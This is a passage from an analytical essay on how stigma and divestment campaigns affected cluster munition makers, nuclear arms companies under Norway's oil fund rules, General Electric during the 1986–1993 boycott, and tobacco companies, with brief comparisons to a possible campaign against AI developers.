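The Convention doesn't mention investment, and governments have interpreted it differently. Belgium became the first country to ban investment in cluster munition producers with a 2007 law, passed before the Convention was adopted. By 2017 ten states had such laws, the same number the campaign had reported two years earlier, and 30 more had said they considered the Convention to prohibit these investments. Others never gave an opinion, including Lithuania, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the campaigns' research arm. The ten laws matter more than the 30 statements because a government's statement doesn't by itself stop a private bank from lending.

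PAX and its partners started the Stop Explosive Investments campaign in 2009 to persuade financial institutions directly. Its regular reports listed the producers, the institutions that financed them and, in a "Hall of Fame", those that had ruled out such investments. According to Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions*, a company counted as a producer if any part of its turnover, "however small", came from cluster munitions or their key components. This rule avoids arguments about how much cluster munitions business is too much and which of a company's divisions a loan funds. PAX generally removed a company from the list only if the company had publicly stated that it had stopped production and PAX found no evidence to the contrary.

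PAX left producers off its lists if it found no investors in them. That makes sense for a campaign about finance, but it means the lists put no pressure on a state arsenal that needs no outside money. Companies on the lists could still attract investment. In 2016, seven years into the campaign, PAX counted 49 financial institutions with about $12.4 billion invested in Textron, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*. By 2017 the campaign listed 88 institutions with policies against investing in producers, but these policies had not cut Textron off from capital.

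### Why three manufacturers left

Singapore Technologies Engineering, one of Asia's largest arms makers, provides the best evidence that investors can influence what arms makers produce. Its chief executive wrote to PAX in 2015 that the company no longer designed, produced or sold antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions or their key components. Stop Explosive Investments' *Singapore Technologies Engineering stops production of cluster munitions* reports that he mentioned investors had often asked about them. No treaty obliged the company to stop, since Singapore has joined neither treaty.

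But the company may have had little business left to lose. Singapore had suspended all exports of cluster munitions in November 2008, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Singapore's Explanation of Vote After Voting on Resolution L.49.Rev.1* (2015), so for seven years the company could have sold them only at home. The investors' questions probably helped it decide to announce its exit, but a company with a thriving export trade might have answered them differently.

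Textron, the last cluster munition maker in the United States, gave other reasons for stopping. Its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice to the US securities regulator dated 30 August, cited "reduced orders" for the company's cluster bomb, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The notice added that sales depended on foreign customers and so needed approval from the White House and Congress, which was difficult to obtain in the "current political environment". Textron expressed no regret about the product, and its spokesman called the bomb "smart" and "reliable", according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016).

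The war in Yemen had changed the political environment. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia used Textron's bombs there in 2015, and Human Rights Watch found several that had not worked properly. The United States allowed exports only of cluster munitions that failed less than 1% of the time, and Textron's was the only one said to meet that standard. In May 2016 the press revealed that the Obama administration had suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to strengthen the suspension, by 216 votes to 204. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016) adds that the United States had not budgeted new money to buy the bombs for itself since 2007.

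Campaigners claim more of the credit. Wareham's *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event* (2016) describes years of questions from activists, investment analysts and journalists, a petition with more than 3,000 signatures, and three activists who chained themselves to the front doors of Textron's headquarters. She calls the treaty "crucial", "even if Textron will never admit it". The research company Profundo also pointed to the growing number of investors with policies against cluster munitions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Newsletter by Profundo discusses Textron's withdrawal from producing cluster munitions* (2016).

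Textron's own explanation fits the facts well, though its silence about protesters doesn't rule out their influence, since companies seldom admit that protesters changed their minds. It had no domestic orders, and its foreign customers needed permission from the US government, which had just become reluctant to give it. The treaty probably contributed by shrinking the market, since the roughly 100 states that had joined by 2016 could not buy the bombs, and none of the known customers was a member. The campaigners' most effective work was probably the field research in Yemen, which embarrassed the government that approved the sales. Orbital ATK, which made a key component of the bomb, also stopped after its final delivery to Textron in 2016.

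In 2020, the South Korean conglomerate Hanwha moved its cluster munition business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry, hoping to improve its brand. Norway's wealth fund had excluded Hanwha because of the business, as The Elec noted. Hanwha then decided to sell the new company instead of keeping it as a subsidiary, reportedly because the connection was hurting its overseas sales, according to Asia Economy's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management*. Asia Economy's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)* reports that a company set up mainly by employees moving to the new business bought it for 7.8 billion won. Stigma evidently hurt Hanwha, but selling the business to people who already worked in it removed the stigma from the parent without ending the work.

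### When governments want the weapons again

According to Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that helps people injured by explosive weapons, the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023. The munitions came from its stockpile, so Textron's announcement seven years earlier did not prevent the transfer. In November 2024 the United States decided to send antipersonnel mines as well. Shaming manufacturers does not remove weapons they have already delivered, whereas the treaties require members to destroy their stocks. Under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, 42 states have finished destroying theirs, a total of 1.49 million munitions, according to Mines Action Canada (2026).

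Production has resumed too. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions, but the country is now producing them again under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. Researchers for the Cluster Munition Coalition found signs that the United States intends to restart its own production. They found evidence of new production in nine countries, including South Korea, so Hanwha's departure did not end the business there. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) still lists Singapore and the United States among 18 states that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. The companies' decisions did not bind their governments, which could order from other manufacturers.

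By contrast, the same researchers have not confirmed any case of a member state making cluster munitions after joining the Convention. Of the 18 countries that have stopped production, all but Argentina are members, as UN News (2025) reports. This doesn't prove that the Convention stopped them, because countries that no longer wanted the weapons were the most likely to join. But membership gave them a legal duty that applied to all their manufacturers, so when one company stopped production, another in the same country could not take over. The Convention also gave campaigners an agreed definition. Textron's bomb met that definition even though it complied with American policy, which made it easy for PAX to list.

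In 2025, some states left the treaties banning these weapons or gave notice that they would. Lithuania's parliament had approved leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions by 103 votes to 1, and the exit took effect in March. Via Baltica's *Lithuania* reports that the president's office had argued that the treaty weakened deterrence. The International Committee of the Red Cross said that no state had ever before renounced a global humanitarian treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the security situation in their region, which for all of them means Russia.

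A company can drop a pledge quietly, but a government leaving the cluster munition treaty has to send the United Nations a full explanation and wait six months. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over (Lex International, 2024). The Mine Ban Treaty has the same rule, which may be why Ukraine tried to "suspend" that treaty instead of leaving it. The campaigners' monitors consider the suspension unlawful, but Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including some 3D-printed ones.

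The withdrawals allow manufacturers to sell antipersonnel mines to their governments again. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from domestic companies, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Campaigners can still name the Polish manufacturers and ask foreign banks to avoid them, but people in Poland may well be grateful to companies supplying an army that expects to need the mines against Russia.

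## Norway's wealth fund and the makers of nuclear weapons

Norway invests its oil and gas income abroad through the Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund. The fund is worth about $2.3 trillion and holds roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares, more than any other investor, according to Sky News Arabia's *صندوق النرويج" قد يعود للاستثمار في شركات الأسلحة النووية*. Since 2004, its rules have barred it from owning shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. The fund names the companies it excludes, and until recently it fully explained each decision, so every exclusion was also a public judgement. Its history shows how long a very large investor can maintain a moral objection to companies its own government depends on.

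### How the fund excluded a company

Parliament set general criteria in 2004 and has revised them several times. The product-based criteria cover certain weapons, tobacco, recreational cannabis, and coal above set thresholds. The conduct-based criteria cover harms such as serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage and gross corruption. A company meets a conduct-based criterion if there is an "unacceptable risk" that it contributes to the harm, so nobody has to prove that it broke a law.

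The Council on Ethics, an independent body of five members with its own staff, searched the fund's holdings for companies that met the criteria. An investigation could take months or years, and the company could comment on a draft of the findings. The council then recommended exclusion or observation, which meant keeping the shares and watching the company. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank, had the final say and usually agreed, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. Until 2015 the finance ministry made these decisions. The bank handled coal companies without the council. It had excluded 65 of them by the end of 2025, more than on any other ground, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

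The bank sold the shares before it announced anything. Traders would have offered less if they had known that such a large owner had to sell. Selling quietly protected Norway's savings, but it also gave up any chance of frightening other investors into selling at the same time. After the sale, the council published its whole recommendation, including the evidence.

Other investors could then use the council's research without paying for it. *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, from the Norwegian trade union confederation LO, calls the recommendations and exclusions an important reference for investors abroad. Dagens PS's *Förslaget* reports that other investors followed the fund in divesting from tobacco and nuclear weapons, and later coal. Neither source says how many investors followed the fund, and some may have had their own reasons to divest.

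The fund's exclusions barely raise a company's cost of capital unless other investors follow. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, if an investor that owns 1.5% of the world's shares is the only one that refuses to hold a company that makes up 0.5% of the market, the company's required return rises by less than a tenth of a basis point. Damage to a company's reputation can matter more, as it apparently did when Hanwha gave up cluster munitions.

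### Which arms makers the rule covers

The weapons criterion in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026) applies to weapons that "in normal use, violate fundamental humanitarian principles", and to "key components" for them. The guidelines, which carry over the older criteria, list nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect.

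"Normal use" refers to what a weapon is designed to do. Soldiers can massacre villagers with rifles, but firing a rifle at an enemy soldier is normal use and breaks no humanitarian principle. A nuclear weapon that worked as designed over a city would kill civilians across a wide area. The council therefore doesn't need to find that anyone has misused the weapon, or used it at all.

A believer in deterrence could object that the normal use of a nuclear weapon is to sit in a submarine and discourage an attack. But it discourages an attack only because firing it would be terrible, so the objection doesn't really show that exploding isn't part of the weapon's purpose. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former secretary-general of NATO, later asked a commission to consider whether deterrence should count.

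The phrase "key components" extends the rule to suppliers. This matters because, as with landmines, the work is spread over many contractors. The fund currently excludes 14 companies over nuclear weapons:

- from the United States, Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics, Huntington Ingalls Industries, L3Harris Technologies, BWX Technologies, Fluor and Jacobs Solutions
- from Europe, Airbus, BAE Systems, Safran and Thales
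- from India, L&T (Larsen & Toubro)

Several of these companies are best known for other work. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large passenger jets, and Fluor and Jacobs are engineering contractors. The rule sets no minimum share of revenue, so it applies to an airliner company even if little of its income comes from missiles.

People still disagree about what counts as a key component of a nuclear weapon. Blueconomy's *Norvegia, il fondo sovrano pronto a investire nelle armi nucleari degli alleati* describes the Italian company Leonardo, of which the fund owns 1.5%, as unconnected to nuclear weapons. *Argumentasjonsnotat Oljefondet* (2025), a briefing by nuclear disarmament campaigners, lists Leonardo, RTX, Leidos, Babcock and Rolls-Royce among the nuclear arms companies the fund still held shares in. One possible explanation is that the rule covers what a company does itself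 or through businesses it controls. Leonardo owns only a quarter of MBDA, which makes France's air-launched nuclear missile, while Airbus and BAE Systems each own 37.5%.

In 2020 a government commission led by the law professor Ola Mestad proposed extending the rule to submarines and other vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, and to lethal autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Norway’s $1 Trillion Fund Should Deepen Weapons Ban, Panel Says* (2020). It also proposed a rule against companies that sell arms to states likely to violate humanitarian law. The conduct-based criteria now include a version of the arms sales rule, but the list of weapons still doesn't name autonomous ones.

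### How many investors did the same

PAX, the Dutch peace organization that listed cluster munition makers, has also tracked investment in nuclear weapons through *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, a project that names the producers and the banks, insurers and funds that finance them. PAX works on it with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of more than 700 organizations that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. ICAN (2026) says its partners have worked with the financial industry since 2013 and some institutions have sold their holdings as a result.

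In the latest count, 301 institutions financed nuclear arms makers, up from 260 in the previous one. (One PAX page gives the earlier figure as 206, apparently a misprint.) Together they held $709 billion in the companies' shares and bonds. That total covers everything the companies make, including airliners, and it grows whenever their share prices rise, as they generally have since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But rising prices don't easily explain the 41 additional institutions. More than a decade after the campaign began, exclusion isn't spreading fast enough to offset the new money.

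### Caterpillar and the suspension of November 2025

The Norwegian system ran into trouble over Caterpillar, an American bulldozer manufacturer. In August 2025 the newspaper *Aftenposten* revealed that the oil fund had invested in a company that maintained bombers used in Gaza. Norway was about to hold an election, and the leader of the Socialist Left party said she would not negotiate a budget with the governing Labour Party until the fund had left a number of companies. According to *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* (Wergeland and Lydersen, 2026), the fund announced on 25 August that it had sold its shares in five Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, whose bulldozers had been used to demolish homes in Gaza.

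Caterpillar came under a criterion based on a company's conduct rather than its products. The council thought there was an unacceptable risk that the company was contributing to serious human rights violations through the way its customer used the bulldozers. The US State Department objected to the decision.

The same reasoning could apply to much larger companies. If Caterpillar was responsible for what the Israeli army did with its machines, a company providing the Israeli state with cloud computing might be responsible too. Stoltenberg told the *Financial Times* that the fund could have been forced to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel, and that divesting from the world's largest companies would undermine its purpose as a broadly diversified investor. He cited a possible sale of up to $230 billion in technology shares, roughly a tenth of the fund.

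On 4 November 2025 parliament suspended ethical exclusions and ordered a review. The government denied that it was worried about upsetting the United States, where the fund has more than half of its assets. But its stated reason and the one it denied concern the same American companies, so the two are hard to separate. In its white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the government warned that people might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and that this could "trigger reactions". Stoltenberg also argued that supply chains had become so integrated that it was hard to tell civil products from military ones.

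The suspension is consistent with the earlier point that investors have the strongest reason to keep shares in the companies that exclusion could hurt most. Ten companies, most of them American technology companies such as Nvidia, Apple and Amazon, make up more than 20% of the value of the fund's shares. The fund pays for a quarter of Norway's public spending, and the government stopped all new ethical exclusions before the fund had divested from any of these large technology companies.

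Under the interim rules, the council still identifies companies that meet the criteria, but it passes their names to the fund's managers, who may raise the problem with the companies. The council can advise the bank to readmit an excluded company but not to exclude another. Existing exclusions remain in force, so the fund still doesn't invest in Lockheed Martin or Caterpillar. It had made no new ethical divestments by October 2026.

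Council member Cecilie Hellestveit resigned over the suspension. Bjørnar Moxnes of the left-wing Red Party complained that the fund's investments in Israeli shares had grown twice as fast as the rest of the fund in the first half of 2026. Wergeland and Lydersen explain that the growth came from rising share prices and that the fund had reduced the number of Israeli companies it held shares in since the summer of 2025. The suspension prevented the council from recommending further sales during this time.

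### What the Gjedrem commission proposed

The review went to a nine-member commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of the central bank. According to its instructions, it would be harder for the fund to remain a global index fund if it couldn't invest in the world's largest companies. The instructions also emphasized growing rivalry between great powers. The left-wing parties had demanded stricter ethics rules before the election, but the commission was mostly asked about the drawbacks of such rules.

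In spring 2025, before the dispute over Caterpillar, the right-wing Progress Party had challenged the nuclear ban on defence grounds, proposing that the fund be allowed to invest in companies that make components for nuclear weapons. The commission considered this argument together with the separate one about technology shares.

The commission delivered its report, *Responsible Financial Management*, on 15 October 2026. The Norwegian School of Economics' *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) explains that the commission would keep the ban on nuclear arms makers but exempt companies based in a nuclear-weapon state that is allied with Norway and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In practice, these states are the United States, Britain and France. One of the commission's members is a professor at the school.

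The exemption would readmit most of the 14 excluded companies. L&T would stay out because India never joined the treaty. Airbus's status is less clear because it is registered in the Netherlands, which has no nuclear weapons of its own. But Tveitdal (2026), in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav*, describes the exemption as covering companies that produce weapons *for* the three allied powers, a description that would include Airbus.

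The commission also wants the Council on Ethics to stop recommending exclusion. The council would assess how serious the risk was, and the bank would decide how to respond, normally by engaging with the company first and excluding it only if that failed. Under this system, the bank would have talked to Caterpillar about its sales to Israel before deciding whether to sell the fund's shares. That might have avoided a dispute with the US government, but it might also have achieved nothing, because a 1% shareholder has little leverage once it has ruled out selling early.

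The commission would also drop the criterion on selling weapons to states that use them unlawfully, one of the additions that resulted from the 2020 review. It warned that people increasingly see ethical investment decisions as political, and that other countries could retaliate against Norway, according to Realtid's *Norska oljefonden kan få investera i kärnvapen efter förslag om regeländring*.

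Reports differ about whether the reasons for exclusions would remain public. Reuters reported that publication would become optional, but NHH says the names of excluded companies and the reasons should stay public. Both could be right if the bank gives brief reasons and no longer has to release the council's full recommendations. Losing these would mostly hurt other investors, who have relied on the evidence in them. It would also weaken the stigma, because a company can dismiss a brief entry on a list more easily than a long account of what it did.

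The bank would have to take special care before excluding any of the fund's largest holdings. Dagens PS reports that the commission cites a central bank study of what would have happened if the fund had left out Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All four are investing heavily in AI. Such a rule would protect the biggest companies from exclusion more than it would protect a small weapons maker, even if they risked causing much greater harm.

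The fund would still exclude companies that make biological weapons, chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and it would keep its rules on coal, tobacco and cannabis. Norway has joined treaties banning all four kinds of weapon, but neither it nor any other NATO member has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. This suggests that an investor's exclusion lasts longer when its government has made the same promise in law, although Norway also needs landmines less than it needs its allies' nuclear protection.

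After a public consultation, the government plans to make its own proposal in spring 2027, and parliament will probably vote in the middle of that year. On 28 October 2026 Svein Richard Brandtzæg, the council's chair, said he would resign if the proposals went through. He called the council the fund's "ethical flagship" and said he could not stay while it became an advisory group without any power, as ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reports. He credits the old procedure with keeping exclusions consistent and out of party politics. That claim is hard to accept in full, because the fund sold its Caterpillar shares in the middle of an election campaign and the backlash ended with parliament suspending the procedure.

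### Buying weapons from companies one refuses to own

Stoltenberg calls it "paradoxical" that Norway relies on its allies' nuclear weapons and buys arms from the companies that help make them, yet forbids its fund to invest in those companies. Norway flies F-35 fighters built by Lockheed Martin, and in August 2025 it chose a British frigate built by BAE Systems. The commission adds that security has deteriorated and that the companies it wants to readmit make weapons Norway needs.

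This is a strong argument against anyone who objects to nuclear arms makers receiving Norwegian money. BAE Systems receives the money when Norway orders a frigate from it, but when the fund buys existing BAE shares, the money goes to their previous owner. If supporting such a company is wrong, Norway has been giving it more support all along by ordering its frigates than it would by owning its shares.

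The Norwegian Red Cross has a different objection: it thinks that readmitting the companies would legitimize investment in weapons of mass destruction. It told the commission that the way Norway invests "contributes to setting standards globally". ICAN wants the companies to give up nuclear weapons work altogether, and its Norwegian campaigners argued for strengthening the ban. On this view, ownership matters because of the message it sends. Owning shares also differs from buying a frigate from the same company, because a shareholder receives part of the profit from its nuclear missiles too.

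Neither side's argument settles the matter for the other. A government can think nuclear weapons are monstrous and still want NATO to have them while Russia does, and for two decades Norway more or less took that position. It was awkward, but a country can depend on something and still decline to profit from it. Norway now feels a greater need for the weapons and their makers, so its refusal to invest looks stranger to voters.

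The old rule was based on what nuclear weapons do to people. Under the proposed exemption, exclusion would also depend on whose weapon it is, which is difficult to defend. The fund could own a company that makes missile parts for the United States but would have to reject one that makes the same parts for India. Defenders can reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty also treats five countries differently. However, the treaty obliges those five to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, and nothing in it suggests that their warheads would do less harm to civilians.

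An exclusion rule for AI companies could prompt the same request. A government that thinks it needs American AI for its defence, or fears that China will build superintelligence first, would have a strong reason to ask for an exemption for allied developers. Such an exemption would readmit most of the companies that the Future of Life Institute's campaign is about.

### The boycott of General Electric, 1986–1993

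An earlier campaign against nuclear weapons in the United States put pressure on a company through its customers rather than its investors. INFACT, a group that had joined the boycott of Nestlé over baby formula, launched a boycott of General Electric in June 1986. General Electric ran a plant in Florida that made neutron generators, devices that help trigger a nuclear explosion. It also sold light bulbs and refrigerators to millions of households and scanners to hospitals.

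The customers didn't need the company the way Norway needs its arms suppliers. A household that disapproved of nuclear weapons could buy another brand of light bulb at about the same price. Hospitals had more at stake, but they too could buy their scanners elsewhere, and they spent far more than households. The company's cheerful slogan, "We bring good things to life", was also an easy target for the campaign. INFACT commissioned a film about the company's nuclear work, *Deadly Deception*, which won the Academy Award for best short documentary in 1992. Its director, Debra Chasnoff, called for the boycott in her acceptance speech.

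In November 1992 General Electric agreed to sell its aerospace business to Martin Marietta, an American defence contractor, for about $3 billion. The sale closed in April 1993, and INFACT ended the boycott that year. Campaigners had good reason to celebrate, since a famous company had left the nuclear weapons business during a boycott over that work.

The timing also fits a simpler explanation. The Cold War had just ended, the US government was cutting military spending, and American defence companies were merging. General Electric sold a large part of its defence business, including non-nuclear work, but continued to make engines for military aircraft. If the boycott had been the main reason, the company could have given up only its nuclear work. The bad publicity probably made the sale more attractive, but the company had a good commercial reason to sell anyway.

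Any moral objections General Electric had were evidently narrow. A few years later it refused to sign Human Rights Watch's landmine pledge. It also accepted Martin Marietta stock as part of the payment for its aerospace business, so it still stood to profit from the work it had sold.

The weapons work continued under its new owner, Martin Marietta, which had already taken over the Florida plant in 1992. The company sold hardly anything that a household could boycott. In 1995 it merged with Lockheed to form Lockheed Martin, which is now on Norway's exclusion list but would come off it under the Gjedrem commission's proposal.

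## How tobacco companies were made disreputable

Lockheed Martin sells to governments, but cigarette makers depend on ordinary people who buy the product every day, many of whom wish they could stop. Health campaigners could therefore shame smokers as well as companies, and they did both. They called both "denormalization", a deliberate effort to make a product, or the industry behind it, socially unacceptable. The term came into tobacco control in the late 1990s, according to *Is the perceived public stigma of smokers associated with value opposites?*.

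Indoor smoking bans denormalize smoking itself, since people who have to go outside to smoke can see that others no longer consider it normal. But the same article cites evidence, mostly from interviews and similar research, that such measures have also stigmatized people who still smoke, including those who have tried to quit and failed. Denormalizing the industry moves the blame from smokers to companies. *Responding to Food Industry Initiatives to Be "Part of the Solution"* quotes a definition in which campaigners turn attention from the smoker's judgement to the company's misbehaviour in marketing a deadly product.

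### From the smoker to the manufacturer

In 1988 California voters approved an extra 25-cent tax on each pack of cigarettes, and from 1989 the state spent part of the money on an anti-smoking campaign. *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement* reports that the programme's stated aim was to make tobacco "less desirable, less acceptable, and less accessible". One of its first television advertisements, in 1990, showed tobacco executives in a smoky room discussing how to replace the customers who had quit or died. The advertisement focused on the companies' motives and did not lecture smokers about their health.

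Florida launched its "truth" campaign for teenagers in April 1998, using money from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry. Teenagers knew that adults disapproved of smoking, which was part of its appeal, so the campaign gave them a company to rebel against instead of their elders. A national version followed in 2000, run by a foundation that the states had set up with money from their own 1998 settlement. In its best-known advertisement, young people pile 1,200 body bags outside the New York headquarters of Philip Morris, one for each American whom tobacco killed that day.

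### Whether blaming the companies reduced smoking

Malone, Grundy and Bero (2012), in *Tobacco industry denormalisation as a tobacco control intervention*, reviewed 60 articles published up to 2010 and concluded that the approach works. In one comparison, youth smoking fell almost twice as fast in states with campaigns against the industry as in states without them. The national "truth" campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in youth smoking up to 2002, according to another study in the review. A third found that young people who had seen more of the campaign were 20% less likely to start smoking over seven years. *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* cites an estimate by Farrelly and colleagues, who followed adolescents from 1997 to 2004, that the campaign may have kept as many as 450,000 young people from starting.

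If the 22% figure is right, nearly four fifths of the fall had other causes. The companies had raised cigarette prices to pay for the 1998 settlement, while many states were raising taxes and restricting smoking indoors. States that paid for advertisements against the industry may also have had stricter laws, which weakens the comparison between states. In California the effects are even harder to separate, because one ballot measure both raised the cigarette tax and paid for the advertisements.

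Comparing "truth" with a rival campaign helps separate the effect of its message from other influences. Philip Morris ran its own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", which did not discuss the industry. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* followed young people over time and found that those who had seen "truth" were more likely to hold antismoking beliefs later, whether their initial risk of smoking was high or low. Among those at high risk, seeing the Philip Morris campaign was not associated with such beliefs. Taxes and smoking bans affected both audiences, so they don't easily explain the difference.

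Randomized trials are less encouraging. Malone and colleagues found three in which researchers showed school students different kinds of antismoking advertisement, and those attacking the industry did not reduce students' intention to smoke. In one of the trials, advertisements about the unpleasant lives of smokers worked better. But among college students, those who saw attacks on the industry were twice as likely to intend to quit as those who saw advertisements about social norms. The trials don't refute the larger studies, because a few advertisements in one sitting can't reproduce a campaign that runs for years. But the evidence that attacking the industry reduces smoking still comes mainly from surveys, and people who gave up smoking may have come to dislike the companies only afterwards. The foundation behind the national campaign also funded at least 12 of the studies that evaluated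 it.

The effect may not last either. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*, surveyed Florida teenagers before and after the state ended its campaign, about 1,800 each time. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen among those aged 16 and over. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* used national data from 2002 to 2017 and found no link between seeing televised campaigns in the last year of school and starting to smoke by the age of 19 or 20. On balance, the campaigns probably reduced youth smoking while they were new and well funded.

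Nearly all of this research measures whether people smoke. Whether they think less of the companies is more relevant to a campaign against AI developers, and the evidence on that is thinner but points the same way. Hersey and colleagues found that young adults in states with aggressive campaigns against the industry had 1.6 times the odds of agreeing that cigarette companies lie, and 2.0 times the odds of believing that the companies deny cigarettes are addictive.

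### Fourteen million documents

Lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release more than 14 million internal documents, and researchers have published over 800 studies based on them, according to *The Policy Dystopia Model*. In a 1963 memo, the general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that the company's business was selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

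The documents shifted blame from smokers toward the companies. The US Surgeon General had announced in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the companies could say that anyone who smoked after that had accepted the risk. That defence is much weaker if the seller knew customers would find it hard to stop and denied it. The documents also showed executives discussing the practice and choosing to continue it, so the companies could hardly claim that it was out of their control.

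In 1999 the US Department of Justice sued the tobacco companies under a law written to fight organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in 2006 and ordered them to pay for advertisements correcting their public statements about addiction, "light" cigarettes, second-hand smoke and the design of cigarettes to deliver more nicotine. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that the advertisements first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, after years of appeals.

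No study can cleanly separate the effect of stigma from that of litigation, because each strengthened the other. Lawsuits produced both the evidence the campaigns used and the money that funded them. Existing public distrust of the companies presumably also made it easier for state attorneys general to sue.

### Who stopped dealing with the industry

Many countries then banned tobacco advertising and sponsorship, and medical journals including *PLOS Medicine* and the *BMJ* stopped publishing industry-funded research. The American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes. The industry's most serious political loss was a treaty rule that requires governments to protect health policy from its interests. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* credits that rule, together with advertising bans and plain packaging, with reducing the companies' influence on policy and their role in public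 health debates. It adds that poorer countries have adopted fewer of these measures.

Investors also dropped tobacco companies. Harvard sold its tobacco shares in 1990, and Norway's oil fund excludes tobacco producers. In 2016 the French insurer AXA announced that it would sell its tobacco shares and stop buying the companies' bonds. Refusing to buy a company's new bonds directly denies it money, but tobacco companies found other lenders.

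The longest public record of what divestment costs an investor comes from the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, which decided in 2000 to divest from tobacco. Axios attributes the decision to public health, but R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers – then rejects – efforts to end tobacco divestment* says the fund presented it as a financial decision, at a time when the companies were facing lawsuits. If the fund expected the lawsuits to ruin the companies, it was wrong.

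*Tobacco Divestment Analysis* (Foresti, 2016), prepared for the fund's board by Foresti's firm, Wilshire, compared the fund's returns with those it would have earned with tobacco shares. By June 2016, divestment had lost the fund $2.39 billion, or $3.68 billion (1.2% of the fund) including what it would have earned on that money in the meantime. Divestment lost money in 14 of 16 years. Foresti's risk model treated a gain and a loss as equally likely in any period. If that were so, a run that bad would happen only about once in 500 attempts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The result fits the extra returns that Hong and Kacperczyk found for sin companies.

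In 2016, investment staff at California's state pension fund proposed buying tobacco shares again. The board's investment committee rejected the proposal by nine votes to three and extended the ban to outside managers, who held about $550 million of tobacco investments. Truth Initiative, the foundation that runs the anti-smoking "truth" campaign, praised the vote in *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment* and argued that smoking had cost California many times more than the fund had given up by divesting. But that comparison supports divestment only if divestment reduces smoking.

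The committee reaffirmed the ban at a lucky time. CalPERS's *Five-Year Divestment Review* (2021) estimated that avoiding tobacco had earned the fund $856 million since the vote. The total loss since the fund first divested from tobacco was still $3.69 billion, because the earlier losses had kept compounding. When the investment committee discussed the subject again in November 2025, a representative of California's park districts, citing the fund's consultant, put the cost of all the fund's active divestments at more than $5.7 billion. Most of that loss is probably due to tobacco, which made up over four fifths of the excluded money in 2021.

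CalPERS's divestment policy states that selling usually results in a "mere transfer of ownership", and its August 2025 statement objects that divesting gives up its "seat at the table" (CalPERS, 2025). The fund has nonetheless kept its tobacco ban for a quarter of a century, which suggests that owning cigarette makers had become embarrassing enough for it to forgo several billion dollars. Newer targets are not yet that embarrassing to own. Campaigners now want California's two big pension funds to leave Palantir, which makes surveillance software, and the carmaker Tesla. A former CalPERS board member asked, "Seriously, why would you not invest in Palantir?", and staff at both funds oppose divestment, according to CalMatters' *With more money than ever, California's biggest pension funds* (2026).

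### Disreputable and still profitable

Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, was worth about $287 billion in June 2026. Institutions and hedge funds owned 79% of its shares, and its investors included a pension fund for public employees in Colorado, according to MarketBeat's *Philip Morris International Inc. $PM Shares Sold by Public Employees Retirement Association*. The shares' one-year return changed sharply during 2026. Early in the year they had risen 37.7% over twelve months, while the American market rose 14.3% (Sarmah, 2026, *Philip Morris Stock*). A few months later they were down 2.8% over twelve months, while the market was up 28.5% (Mondal, 2026, *Philip Morris Stock*). By July, tobacco shares were again among the biggest recent winners.

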